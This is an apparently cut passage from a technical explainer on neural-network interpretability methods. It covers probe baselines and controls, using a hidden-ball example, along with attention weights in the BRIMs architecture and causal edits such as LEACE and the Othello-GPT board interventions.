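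A probe can also succeed because the information was easy to get from the input. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's basic word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights and trained a linear probe on the output. The probe's accuracy was 96.3%, against 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's trained second layer. On accuracy alone, training that layer seems to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was much lower for the untrained network (20.6 against 31.4), because its probe seems to have depended much more on recognising individual words.

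Recurrent networks with random weights also keep a fading trace of their recent inputs, so a probe may recover the ball's last position from an untrained network for a few frames after the curtain closes. A probe should therefore score higher on a trained network than on an untrained copy, and the gap should remain late in the hidden period, when the untrained network's trace has faded.

The raw-input baseline is the same probe trained directly on the pixels. When the ball is hidden, the current frame alone is too weak a comparison because it shows only the curtain. The baseline should also receive the earlier frames, since the network received them. *Before the Choice* (2026) treats such baselines as part of defining what a probe measures, because a network can only make the information in its input more accessible, and the baselines show how accessible it was to begin with.

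What a probe's score shows depends on what it is compared with. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained linear probes on VideoMAE, a 12-block model that learned by filling in masked parts of videos. The probes had to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as a video in which an object vanishes behind a screen and reappears somewhere else. Accuracy peaked at 70.1% in the sixth block, but the first block already scored 69.8%, and the difference is much smaller than the variation between test runs. The five blocks after the first therefore added nothing that this probe could detect. Comparing the peak only with the 50% expected from guessing would make it look as though knowledge of physics emerges in the middle of the network.

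### Information that the network doesn't need

A network may also encode a property that doesn't help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. A probe on a network trained on this set still told past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on the same number of sentences of mixed tense.

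Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the tense scores fell to between 61% and 64%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. The scores were still about the same whether or not tense could help.

Ravichander and colleagues then used artificial strings instead of language. They trained networks to classify whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller states encoded less information about the c, so networks probably encode it partly because they have spare capacity.

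We could run a similar test with the ball by training a second network on videos that always end while the ball is still hidden, so that the hidden position never affects a frame the network has to predict. If a probe reads the position equally well from both networks, the original's score is no evidence that predicting the ball's return led the network to encode the position. If the probe does clearly better on the original, that would be better evidence, but we would still need an intervention to show that the network uses the position when it predicts.

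### Ten hidden frames and three cheap guesses

Suppose the ball moves right at 2 pixels a frame in every video. A curtain covers the whole picture for ten frames, always starting at the same point in the video, and the ball is last visible at pixel 15, 20 or 25, equally often. A probe's estimates should be compared with three guesses that need no network. The table gives each guess for a ball last seen at pixel 25, whose true position is 27, 35 and 45 at hidden frames 1, 5 and 10.

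| Guess | Frame 1 | Frame 5 | Frame 10 | Average error, all balls | $R^2$, all balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last seen position | 25 | 25 | 25 | 11 pixels | −2.1 |
| Average position at that time step | 22 | 30 | 40 | 3.3 pixels | 0.66 |
| Straight-line extrapolation | 27 | 35 | 45 | 0 pixels | 1 |

Guessing the last seen position gives a negative $R^2$ because it does worse than always guessing the overall average. A linear probe that could read only the last seen position would add a constant 11 pixels to allow for the motion and reach an $R^2$ of 0.34.

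The average position at each time step is the easiest guess to overlook. It uses only the frame number and no information about the particular ball, yet it reaches an $R^2$ of 0.66. A probe that scored 0.60 on these videos would sound fairly successful but would predict the ball's position less accurately than this guess.

Extrapolation gives the ball's exact position here, so no probe can beat it. If $s$ is the last seen position and $k$ is the number of hidden frames so far, the ball is at $s + 2k$. A linear probe can learn this formula from a layer that stores $s$ and $k$. The probe would then predict the current position perfectly even though nothing in the network represents that position.

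Varying the speed makes this harder. If the ball moves at 1, 2 or 3 pixels a frame, its position is $s + vk$, where $v$ is the speed. A linear probe can't multiply two stored numbers, but it can approximate their product well. Given only $s$, $v$ and $k$, the best linear formula reaches an $R^2$ of 0.93 on these videos, so a score of 0.90 would not show that the network had done the multiplication. A nonlinear probe could do the multiplication itself and score close to 1.

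The frame number is what Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls a nuisance, a property that differs from the target but may correlate with it. Klein's simplest case shows why accuracy can't reveal whether a nuisance affects a probe's score. A probe is meant to score restaurant reviews for good service, but it also adds 0.5 points whenever the food was good. Reviews with good service score 1 or 1.5, and the others score 0 or 0.5. A cut-off at 0.75 separates the two groups perfectly, even though changing only the food changes the score.

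Klein then tested real probes on two language models. In reviews where the sentiment about food and service usually matched, many probes for service were about equally accurate. Klein took pairs of reviews that differed only in the sentiment about the food and measured how much the service score changed. For one model, the change ranged from 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service, depending on the probe. The main cause was the correlation in the probes' training data. When Klein trained the probes on reviews in which the sentiment about food and service was unrelated, the change mostly disappeared.

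Mirroring half the videos, so that the ball moves left in them, breaks the link between time and position. The average position is then the same at every hidden frame, so predicting position from time alone scores 0. Extrapolation still scores 1, so separating it from tracking requires a different change.

### A bounce behind the curtain

Suppose the ball was last seen at pixel 20, moving right at 2 pixels a frame towards a wall at pixel 30, where it bounces back. It reaches the wall at hidden frame 5 and is back at pixel 20 by frame 10. Straight-line extrapolation is exact up to the wall, but then its error grows by 4 pixels each frame. At frame 10 it puts the ball at pixel 40, an error of 20 pixels. An estimate that takes the wall into account stays correct throughout, so only the frames after the bounce distinguish the two.

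The other guesses can be surprisingly accurate on this path. At frame 10 the ball is back where it disappeared, so guessing the last seen position is correct. Over all ten frames, that guess has an average error of 5 pixels, against 6 for extrapolation. Comparing the probe only with extrapolation would therefore use the weaker baseline. Reporting the error frame by frame avoids this problem, as does ending some videos before the ball returns to where it disappeared.

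The test is fair only if the wall is visible before the curtain closes, because otherwise the network cannot know about it. Some videos must also have no wall, and the wall's position must vary among the rest, because if every ball bounced at pixel 30, the average position at each time step would include the bounce.

Even when the hidden object bounces off a wall, a network could store its starting position, its speed and the wall's position instead of a running estimate of where it is, and the probe could calculate the current position from those. But the bounce puts a kink in the formula for that position, which a linear probe can't reproduce. A high score from a linear probe across frames before and after the bounce is therefore much better evidence of tracking than the same score on a straight path.

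### Training the probe on visible or hidden balls

The choice of training frames changes what the probe tests. In the earlier example, the layer stores only the latest visible position and a count of hidden frames. A linear probe trained on hidden frames learns to combine the two into the correct current position.

If the ball is visible in every training frame, the count is always zero and the stored position always equals the current one, so the probe learns to read the stored position. For a ball last seen at pixel 25, it still gives 25 at hidden frame 10, an error of 20 pixels. This second probe's error shows that the network remembers where the ball was last seen but does not update that position while the ball is hidden.

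The probe trained on visible balls is therefore a harder test, because it was not trained on the layer's activity while balls were hidden. If it succeeds at frame 10 and on bounces, the network must be keeping an up-to-date position in much the same format for seen and unseen balls. That is close to what people mean when they say a network represents the ball as still being there.

Failure is harder to interpret. A probe trained on visible balls may fail on hidden ones because it learned to read units that respond only while the ball is in view, even if other units track the ball once it is hidden. Training a second probe on hidden balls makes the results easier to interpret. If only the second probe succeeds, the layer contains enough information to work out the position, but either the layer encodes the position differently once the ball is hidden or the probe does some of the calculation.

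### Linear or nonlinear?

*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be, and reports both linear and nonlinear scores. Some favor linear probes partly because they can compute less on their own. Also, a unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network can easily read whatever a linear probe can. Linear readouts work well in many models, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a theory that attributes this to constraints in the models' architecture.

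However, networks store some things in nonlinear form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Hewitt and Liang themselves found that nonlinear probes tuned for selectivity were still the most accurate at recovering sentence structure.

Whether some video models represent physical plausibility "well" depends almost entirely on the choice of probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including three versions of V-JEPA, which learns by predicting its own internal description of masked parts of a video. The probes classified pairs of similar videos, one physically plausible and one not, and a pair counted only if both answers were right. On the V-JEPA models, linear probes got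 43–48% of pairs right, nonlinear probes 72–88%, and probes with their own attention layers 92–95%.

Punzo and colleagues checked whether the attention probes were too powerful by retraining them on random labels, and the scores fell to between 9% and 17%. This check is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's control task, where the same words return in the test and a probe can score well by memorising their labels. Random labels on videos have no pattern that carries over to new videos, so even a very powerful probe would fail. The low scores therefore don't show how much of the physics the attention probe computes itself. Running the probe on an untrained video model would be more informative.

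*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest warning against unlimited readouts. It studies a more demanding method than probing, in which a researcher translates a network's activity into the variables of a proposed algorithm, swaps their values between runs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. In experiments, the method produced a perfect match even with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. The result doesn't cover ordinary probes, but they have a similar problem, because a flexible enough readout can supply the structure it is supposed to find.

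*Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers can game accuracy or simplicity if they report only one, and that they should consider the trade-off between them. For hidden positions, a linear probe is the better starting point because it can't multiply speed by time or reproduce a bounce. A nonlinear probe is also useful if researchers run the same probe on the untrained network and the raw frames. Its lead over those baselines is more informative than its lead over the linear probe.

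### When the score is low

A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. A network with a state of 64 numbers repeated the whole sequence correctly 97% of the time. Its state at the end of the input must have contained the sequence, because the network had nowhere else to store it. Yet neither a linear probe nor an ordinary nonlinear one could recover the sequence from that state.

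The network had stored the symbols on top of one another at different scales, with the first symbol largest. It could output the largest symbol and receive that output as its next input. It then used the input to cancel that symbol, which exposed the next one. A probe designed for this format recovered the sequence with 98% accuracy. Networks with 512 or more numbers in their state stored the symbol at each place in the sequence in its own linear part of the state. The modules in BRIMs are also small recurrent networks, so a low probe score on one of its layers could have a similar cause.

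The experimenter may also have trained the probe to predict the wrong quantity. Lee and colleagues cite the example of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes told black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". A network that follows a hidden ball might likewise represent the ball's distance from the wall, or the number of frames until it reappears, better than its position in the picture.

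A low score is stronger evidence that information is missing if the same probe succeeds where the information is known to be present. Csordás and colleagues trained a probe with the same design as the network's own decoder, and it recovered the sequence. For the ball, one could train a network to report its position while it is hidden, then check that the probe can read that position from an earlier layer.

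Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation is testable only if it names the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and distinguishes between forming a representation and using it. For a probe of hidden positions, a report should state:

- the network, the layer, the exact quantity (such as the position in the current frame or the next one) and the test videos;
- the type and size of the probe, and whether its training frames showed the ball or hid it;
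- the error in pixels at each hidden frame, with straight paths and bounces listed separately;
- the errors of the last seen position, straight-line extrapolation and the average position at that time step, on the same frames;
- the same probe's score on an untrained copy of the network, on the raw frames up to that point, and with positions shuffled between videos at the same time step;
- for a low score, a case in which the same probe succeeds;
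- whether the claim is that the layer contains the position or that the network uses it, and which intervention supports a claim of use.

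## Noisy pixels and a curtain: when the lower layer attends upward

A probe can't show whether the lower layer uses what the higher layer contains, so Mittal and colleagues tested that half of their claim by looking at how the lower layer's modules divide their attention among the input, the higher layer and the null source. If the lower layer relies on the higher one when the input is poor, its attention to the higher layer should rise when noise spoils a picture or a curtain hides an object. They report that it does in both cases. They also trained networks with and without the downward connection to see how much it helped.

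### Photographs read one pixel at a time

The noise experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The network receives the pixels one by one in a fixed order, then names the image's class. On average, the higher layer received 2.86% of the lower layer's attention, compared with 33% under an even split among the three sources. Yet in 95.1% of the images, the higher layer received a weight of 50% or more at least five times. The lower layer therefore seems to use the higher one rarely, but heavily when it does.

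The second figure is less impressive than it seems because the sequences are so long. A 32 by 32 image takes 1,024 steps, so five steps are about 0.5% of the sequence. An average upward attention weight of 2.86% could come from about 58 steps with a weight of 50% and no upward attention at the rest. It could also come from five steps at 50% and a steady 2.6% at all the others, which would be a very different way of using a higher layer.

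Knowing where in the image the heavy use occurs would help explain it. If it occurs at the edges of objects, the lower layer may be using context to interpret an ambiguous pixel. If it occurs at the start of each row, it may have more to do with the reading order, since the previous pixel came from the opposite side of the image.

Mittal and colleagues then replaced pixels in the test images with random values and plotted the weights on the input, the null source and the higher layer. With random pixels, the weight on the input falls and the weight on the higher layer rises, as we would expect from the Kalman filter. The paper doesn't put numbers on the shift, so the plots mainly show its direction.

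### A rise that the softmax partly guarantees

Attention weights must add up to 1, so when one source loses weight, the others gain it. The earlier invented scores for a module with a clear view show how large this effect can be. Suppose noise lowers the score of the layer below and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Input | Scores (null, below, above) | Weights (null, below, above) |
|---|---|---|
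| Clean | 0, 2, 1 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 |
| Noisy | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.19, 0.31, 0.51 |

The weight on the higher layer more than doubles, although that layer's score is still 1. The same would happen if the higher layer contained only random numbers, as long as its key gave the same score. A rising weight can therefore show that the network scores random pixels as a poor match without showing that the higher layer contains anything useful.

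The null source offers a way to check. For any one module at one step, if $s$ stands for a source's score,

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{above}}}{\alpha_{\text{null}}} = e^{\,s_{\text{above}} - s_{\text{null}}},$$

and the input's score has dropped out. In the example, the ratio is about 2.7 in both rows. If the ratio rises in noise, the network has come to favour the higher layer over taking in nothing, which is better evidence that it treats the higher layer as a substitute for the input. If the ratio stays the same, the higher layer has only inherited part of the input's share.

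Attention that the higher layer gains only because the observation lost it can still be useful. The prediction in a Kalman filter gains weight the same way. But the filter is designed to make its prediction a sensible estimate, whereas a network's higher layer might not contain one.

Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, try to avoid this side effect of the softmax. They multiply each source's weighted contribution by a learned gate between 0.05 and 1 and don't rescale the results, so the weight taken from one source doesn't pass to the others. They tested this on a task where a model picks out the passages that support the answer to a question. The average gate was 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for irrelevant ones, but a standard ranking score rose only from 0.9111 to 0.9141.

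Random pixels also look unlike natural photographs, so their low score may be a general reaction to unfamiliar input. We could test this by replacing part of the photograph with a patch from another photograph. The patch would look normal but be useless for naming the class. If the weight on the higher layer still rose, the network would have to be comparing the new pixels with what it had seen before, which is much closer to using an expectation.

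### The ball behind the curtain

Mittal and colleagues tested hidden objects using videos of bouncing balls with a curtain over part of the picture. The network received 15 frames and predicted the next 35. They report that top-down attention is higher when a ball is hidden, but they give no figure. The increase could be from 24% to 26% or from 24% to 74%, and only the larger change would suggest that the lower layer has substantially changed where it gets its information.

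Frames with a hidden ball also differ from other frames in ways unrelated to memory. They show fewer balls, which alone might make the lower layer attend upward. Hidden balls might also be more common late in the video, when the network's errors have built up.

A pair of videos would separate these explanations. In one, a ball rolls behind the curtain, and the other is the same except that this ball never appears. While the ball is hidden, the two videos show identical frames, so any difference in attention must come from what the network has retained. If the weight on the higher layer is greater in the first video, having seen the ball earlier caused the increase. If the weights are the same, the network is responding to the curtain or to the emptier picture.

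### Content from one network, attention from another

Mittal and colleagues want to show that the higher layer's estimates of where objects are guide the lower layer, especially when the input is poor. The location probe came from a network trained to predict moving digits, the noise result from a second network trained to classify photographs, and the curtain result from a third trained on bouncing balls. They never measured both what the higher layer represented and how much the lower layer attended to it in the same network.

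This matters most for the noise result, because the photographs contain no moving object and the higher layer has no changing position to track. It might hold the colours seen so far or a provisional guess at the class, and either could help when pixels are missing. The higher layer of the digit network may well contain the digits' positions, but the paper doesn't report whether the lower layer attended to it more when one digit covered another.

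An experimenter could measure both in the bouncing-ball network by probing the higher layer for the hidden ball's position and recording the lower layer's attention weights on the same frames. If attention to the higher layer rose most on frames where the probe found an accurate position, that would strengthen the case that the lower layer relies on a belief about the ball. If it rose just as much when the higher layer had lost track of the ball, the lower layer would be responding to the missing input, regardless of what the higher layer contained.

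### What the weights leave out

The size of a source's value vector matters as much as its attention weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured a source's contribution as

$$\lVert \alpha_j\, f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_j \lVert f(x_j) \rVert,$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector that source $j$ adds to the mixture. They studied BERT, a language model that gives remarkably large attention weights to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. The vectors for this token turned out to be small, and they were generally smallest where the weights were largest, so the token contributed little.

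The same could happen in BRIMs. If the higher layer has a weight of 0.74 and a value vector of length 0.5, its contribution has length 0.37. If the input has a weight of 0.16 and a value vector of length 4, its contribution has length 0.64, which is larger even though the higher layer received more than four times as much attention. Noise could change the vectors as well as the weights, so the plotted curves alone don't show how the contributions changed.

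Kobayashi and colleagues' result supports the idea that BERT uses the separator to take in nothing. BRIMs has a null source designed for this purpose, which makes its attention weights harder to compare. Suppose a module gives 0.80 to null, 0.15 to the higher layer and 0.05 to the input. Three quarters of its attention to real sources goes upward, but if the vectors are of equal length, the mixture is small. Another module might give 0.10 to null, 0.40 to the higher layer and 0.50 to the input, so it takes in much more from above but still depends more on the input. The network also discards the mixtures of inactive modules, so an average that included them would count attention that had no effect on the lower layer's state.

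The attention weights don't cover the lower layer's own memory, which is their largest omission when the ball is hidden. An active module could carry the ball's position forward by itself while giving 90% of its attention to the higher layer. The weights would look the same if the module had forgotten the ball and depended completely on the higher layer.

Two recent studies of transformers suggest how much information can bypass attention weights. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) copied activity between runs that differed in the evidence the model had seen. Part of that difference passed through attention, but the skip connection, which carries a position's existing state past the attention step, recovered 46.9% of the difference on its own.

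*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a related test, in which researchers copied a whole internal state from one run to another and measured the change in the output. When they repeated the copy with the attention weights held fixed, the effect was still 90% as large, so most of it depended on the content the network passed along rather than on changes in where it attended. Similarly, in a network with feedback, the higher layer's message could change from "position 13" to "position 16" while the attention weight on it stayed at 0.74.

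### Is attention an explanation?

Language model researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent networks that read a text, take a weighted average of the states at each word and classify the result. They compared each word's weight with how sensitive the prediction was to that word, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orderings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.37 for film reviews, and only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes of newsgroup posts.

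Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights in trained networks. In one film review, shuffling them at random typically changed the network's output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For many texts, they found a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. The main exception was a task on hospital records, where a few words clearly indicated diabetes. When the network attended to those words, moving its attention elsewhere changed the answer.

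The correlations were much higher in simpler networks that processed each word separately, at about 0.65 for both film reviews and newsgroup posts. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent layer causes the lower correlations. Its state at one word can carry information from all the others, so attention to that state is not the same as attention to the word.

BRIMs has this problem in an extreme form, since the higher layer's previous state can depend on every earlier pixel, including the one immediately before. When the lower layer attends upward during noise, it may be receiving an expectation about the whole picture or a copy of the last clean pixel, which is also a top-down signal but hardly a belief.

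Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a milder conclusion from similar experiments on text classifiers. They found that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of parts of the input but isn't a reliable indicator of it.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights separately for each text without changing the part of the network that computes them. Weights that no trained network would produce are weak evidence about the weights that networks do produce. They also argued that one explanation can be valid even if others exist.

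To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to match the original predictions with different attention. They succeeded, though the attention usually differed less than in the earlier experiment. They then tested the original weights, the alternative weights and equal weights in a simple classifier that looked at each word in isolation. On film reviews, where a perfect score is 1, the classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights had evidently captured something real about which words mattered. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the alternative networks should worry anyone who wants the one true account of how a network reached its answer.

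Their simplest test would be easy to adapt to BRIMs. They forced networks to give every word equal weight and retrained them. The score on news articles hardly changed (0.964 to 0.960), so learned attention contributed little on that task. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The equivalent for BRIMs would be a network that always splits its attention equally between the input and the higher layer, with the selection of modules left as it is. If that network were just as accurate with random pixels as the original, the shift in the plotted curves would not matter for accuracy.

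Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight copies of each network from different random starting points. For records of patients without diabetes, attention varied considerably between copies trained on the same task. The noise curves would therefore be more convincing if they had the same shape in several trained copies of BRIMs.

By 2026, the usual position is that attention weights are clues that need experimental support. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the dispute and conclude that attention is a partial signal, useful for forming hypotheses that researchers must test by changing the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to methods for explaining predictions, recommends going beyond the raw attention map, and one of the methods it describes also traces influence through the feed-forward parts of a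 transformer, which attention maps leave out.

Some researchers still use attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter and uses attention to pick out the sentences in a legal case that led to a prediction. But it also removes those sentences to check whether the prediction changes.

Recent experiments show why the check is necessary. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a transformer trained on a problem in number theory received a list of numbers. Position 31 had the largest effect on its answer but received almost no attention. Position 11 was among the two most attended positions but not among the ten with the largest effects. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model told not to use a particular word. The model's attention to the instruction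 was nearly identical whether or not it used the word.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly raised language models' attention to punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" by 16–24%. Two models performed no differently, a third seemed to get slightly worse, and a fourth showed gains and losses that roughly cancelled out. This is limited evidence that attention doesn't affect performance, because the weights were tiny to begin with, at about 0.011. The researchers also confirmed the increase only for words five tokens away, but measured performance at 40 to 90. A shift from 0.24 to 0.74 in BRIMs would be far larger and might well matter.

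The noise and curtain results are also a clue that the lower layer takes in more from the higher layer when its own input is poor, and they need the same kind of check.

### Training with and without feedback

Mittal and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without the downward connection, averaging over three runs. They trained the networks on small images and tested them on larger ones, still one pixel at a time. The results varied a great deal, and these two comparisons point in opposite directions:

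| Network | Test | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of modules (BRIMs when feedback is present) | CIFAR-10 photographs, 32 by 32 | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Two-layer LSTM with attention | Handwritten digits, 24 by 24 | 31.0% | 20.8% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time in both tests. The modular network's gain of 5.4 points is the best evidence that its downward connection helps. The LSTM lost 10.2 points, which shows that adding a higher layer and a way to attend to it doesn't always help.

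Neither comparison measures how much a trained network relies on its feedback connection, though. Retraining without feedback shows how well a network can do when it never has that connection. Such a network can learn to keep the necessary information in its lower layer, so it might match a network with feedback even if the second network would fail completely without its downward signal.

A connection that hurts performance can be a sign that the lower layer relies on it. The LSTM was trained on 14-by-14-pixel digits, which take 196 steps, and tested on images that take 576. Its lower layer may have learned to depend on a top-down signal that became misleading on the longer sequences. A network that ignored the signal would have avoided this problem. Feedback might also have made the LSTM harder to train, in which case it should do worse on images of the original size too.

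The tests also varied the size of the images but not their quality, so they don't show whether feedback helps more when the input is noisy or an object is hidden. *Warranted Attention* offers a useful design for that experiment. Yu and Ha compared a model without an extra path, the same model with the path always fully open, and the same model with a learned gate on the path. In a model that predicts political events from past ones, the open path lowered the ranking score by 0.0093 on one data set. Adding the gate raised it by 0.0094, so the gated model scored almost exactly the same as the model without the path.

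For BRIMs, the three versions would have no feedback, feedback with a fixed weight and feedback with learned attention. The experimenter would test all three on clean images and on images with increasing numbers of random pixels. If the network with learned attention outperformed the one with a fixed weight by a wider margin as the noise increased, the shift in attention towards the higher layer would be helping the prediction. If the margin stayed the same, the downward connection might still be useful, but the extra attention during noise would not be the reason.

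## Editing the higher layer to see whether the prediction moves

A probe shows what the higher layer contains, and attention weights show how often the lower layer draws on it. To find out whether the prediction depends on that content, an experimenter has to change something inside the trained network and run it again. They can cut the connection between the layers, erase one piece of information from the higher layer, or replace it with a different value.

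### Cutting, erasing and overwriting

The simplest intervention replaces the top-down signal with zeros while the trained network runs. Rodrigues and Kang did roughly this when they wiped the high-level state of their puzzle solver. But a network may never have received zeros during training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. Replacing the signal with its average over many videos disrupts the network less. BRIMs seems to offer an even better substitute, because its modules already receive zeros from a null source during training. However, the weight on that source also determines which modules update, so the experimenter would have to hold the choice of modules fixed.

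Cutting the connection removes everything it carries. If the ball then comes out in the wrong place, the lower layer may have lost the ball's position, its shape, or something else it needed.

Erasure is more selective. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a version in which the experimenter trains a linear probe, deletes the direction it reads from the activations, and repeats with a new probe until no linear probe can recover the information. If the network's behaviour then gets worse, the network was probably using that information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) showed that this procedure also makes random changes to the rest of the activations, and that two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, are more precise.

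One of the two is LEACE. When the experimenter knows the true value for every example, as with the ball's position $p$, *LEACE* (2023) gives the edit as

$$h' = h - \Sigma_{hp}\,\Sigma_{pp}^{-1}\,(p - \bar{p}),$$

where $\Sigma_{hp}$ is the covariance between the activations and the position, $\Sigma_{pp}$ is the variance of the position and $\bar{p}$ is its average. Suppose one unit's activity rises by 0.3 for each pixel the ball moves right. When the ball is at 45 and the average is 35, the formula subtracts 3 from that unit. Afterwards no linear correlation with position is left, and no smaller edit would achieve this.

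Nonlinear information about position can survive LEACE. If the balls are spread evenly around the centre, a unit that stores the squared distance from the centre has no linear correlation with position, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. The edit can also remove too much. If every ball moves right, position and elapsed time increase together, so erasing position also erases much of the information about time. Mirroring half the videos also solves this problem.

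If erasure has no effect, the network may still use the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. *Amnesic Probing* assumes that a model can't use information that a probe predicts no better than chance. But the recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues repeated sequences that ordinary probes could not find.

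Overwriting tests whether a piece of information is enough to produce a behaviour. The experimenter can push the activations towards a chosen value or copy them from another run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a general formula for copying one variable. In its linear form it is

$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\left[(I-D)\,W h_{\text{recipient}} + D\,W h_{\text{donor}}\right].$$

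The learned matrix $W$ re-expresses the activations so that the variable has its own coordinates. $D$ selects those coordinates from the donor, and $I-D$ keeps the others from the recipient. If $D$ selects every coordinate, the formula copies the donor's whole state.

### Othello-GPT

The classic example of overwriting is an experiment with Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves. The training data contained the move lists of 20 million random games but not the board itself, so the board was a latent state, much like the position of a hidden ball.

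The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% for a version whose training data left out every game starting with a particular one of the four opening moves. Nonlinear probes misread the contents of a square as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy.

Li and colleagues then edited the board inside the network. They took a game in progress, chose one disc and changed its colour in the activations, using the probe as a guide:

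$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation at the latest move, $p_\theta$ is the probe, $B'$ is the board with the changed disc, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$. Repeating this small step with step size $\alpha$, while keeping the probe fixed, changes the activation until the probe's output matches $B'$.

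Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. If the network uses the board it represents to predict moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on $B'$, even though the list of moves it received hasn't changed.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a much simpler edit. They used linear probes with the labels "mine" and "yours", which work much better than "black" and "white". To change a disc, they added the probe's direction for the new label to the activations, $x' = x + \alpha w$. They could also remove a disc by adding the direction for "empty".

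Both teams scored the edits the same way. If $N$ moves were legal on the edited board, they took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

| Edit | Probe | Average errors without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc, board reachable in play | nonlinear | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc, board unreachable in play | nonlinear | 2.59 | 0.06 |
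| Change a disc's colour | linear | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | linear | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Both lists contain $N$ moves, so each wrong prediction counts twice, once as an illegal move included and once as a legal move missed. An average of 0.12 therefore means about one wrong prediction per 17 test boards.

The unreachable boards are the most convincing case. No legal game leads to them, so the network can't have learned the right moves by associating them with similar games. Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn to see which ones affected a predicted move. The squares that mattered most were nearly always the ones that made the move legal.

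Othello-GPT has no top-down connection, so these edits test whether a network uses a latent state, but they can't show that a higher layer passes that state to a lower layer.

### Edits that the network repairs

Li and colleagues edited five layers in succession because a single edit tended not to last. In one example, they changed a disc after the fifth layer, and the sixth layer changed it back. The layers above an edit can still read the activations at earlier moves, which reflect the original board. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the network no longer reversed it.

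*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the network's activations to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from. Controlling the board may require edits at several layers, even if it can be read from one. Editing a single layer still had some effect.

Nanda and colleagues added their directions at every layer, and later studies did the same. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, warn that this has the strongest effect but may go further than necessary, and that it is still unknown how the network compensates for edits to single layers. An edit at every layer shows what the network does when all its copies of the board include the new disc, but not how much it normally depends on any one copy.

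The network may also have a second way to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that had the complete board with the first layer that had the right moves. From about the middle of the game, the right moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. A simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the network would otherwise have computed its moves from the board.

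### What the follow-ups added

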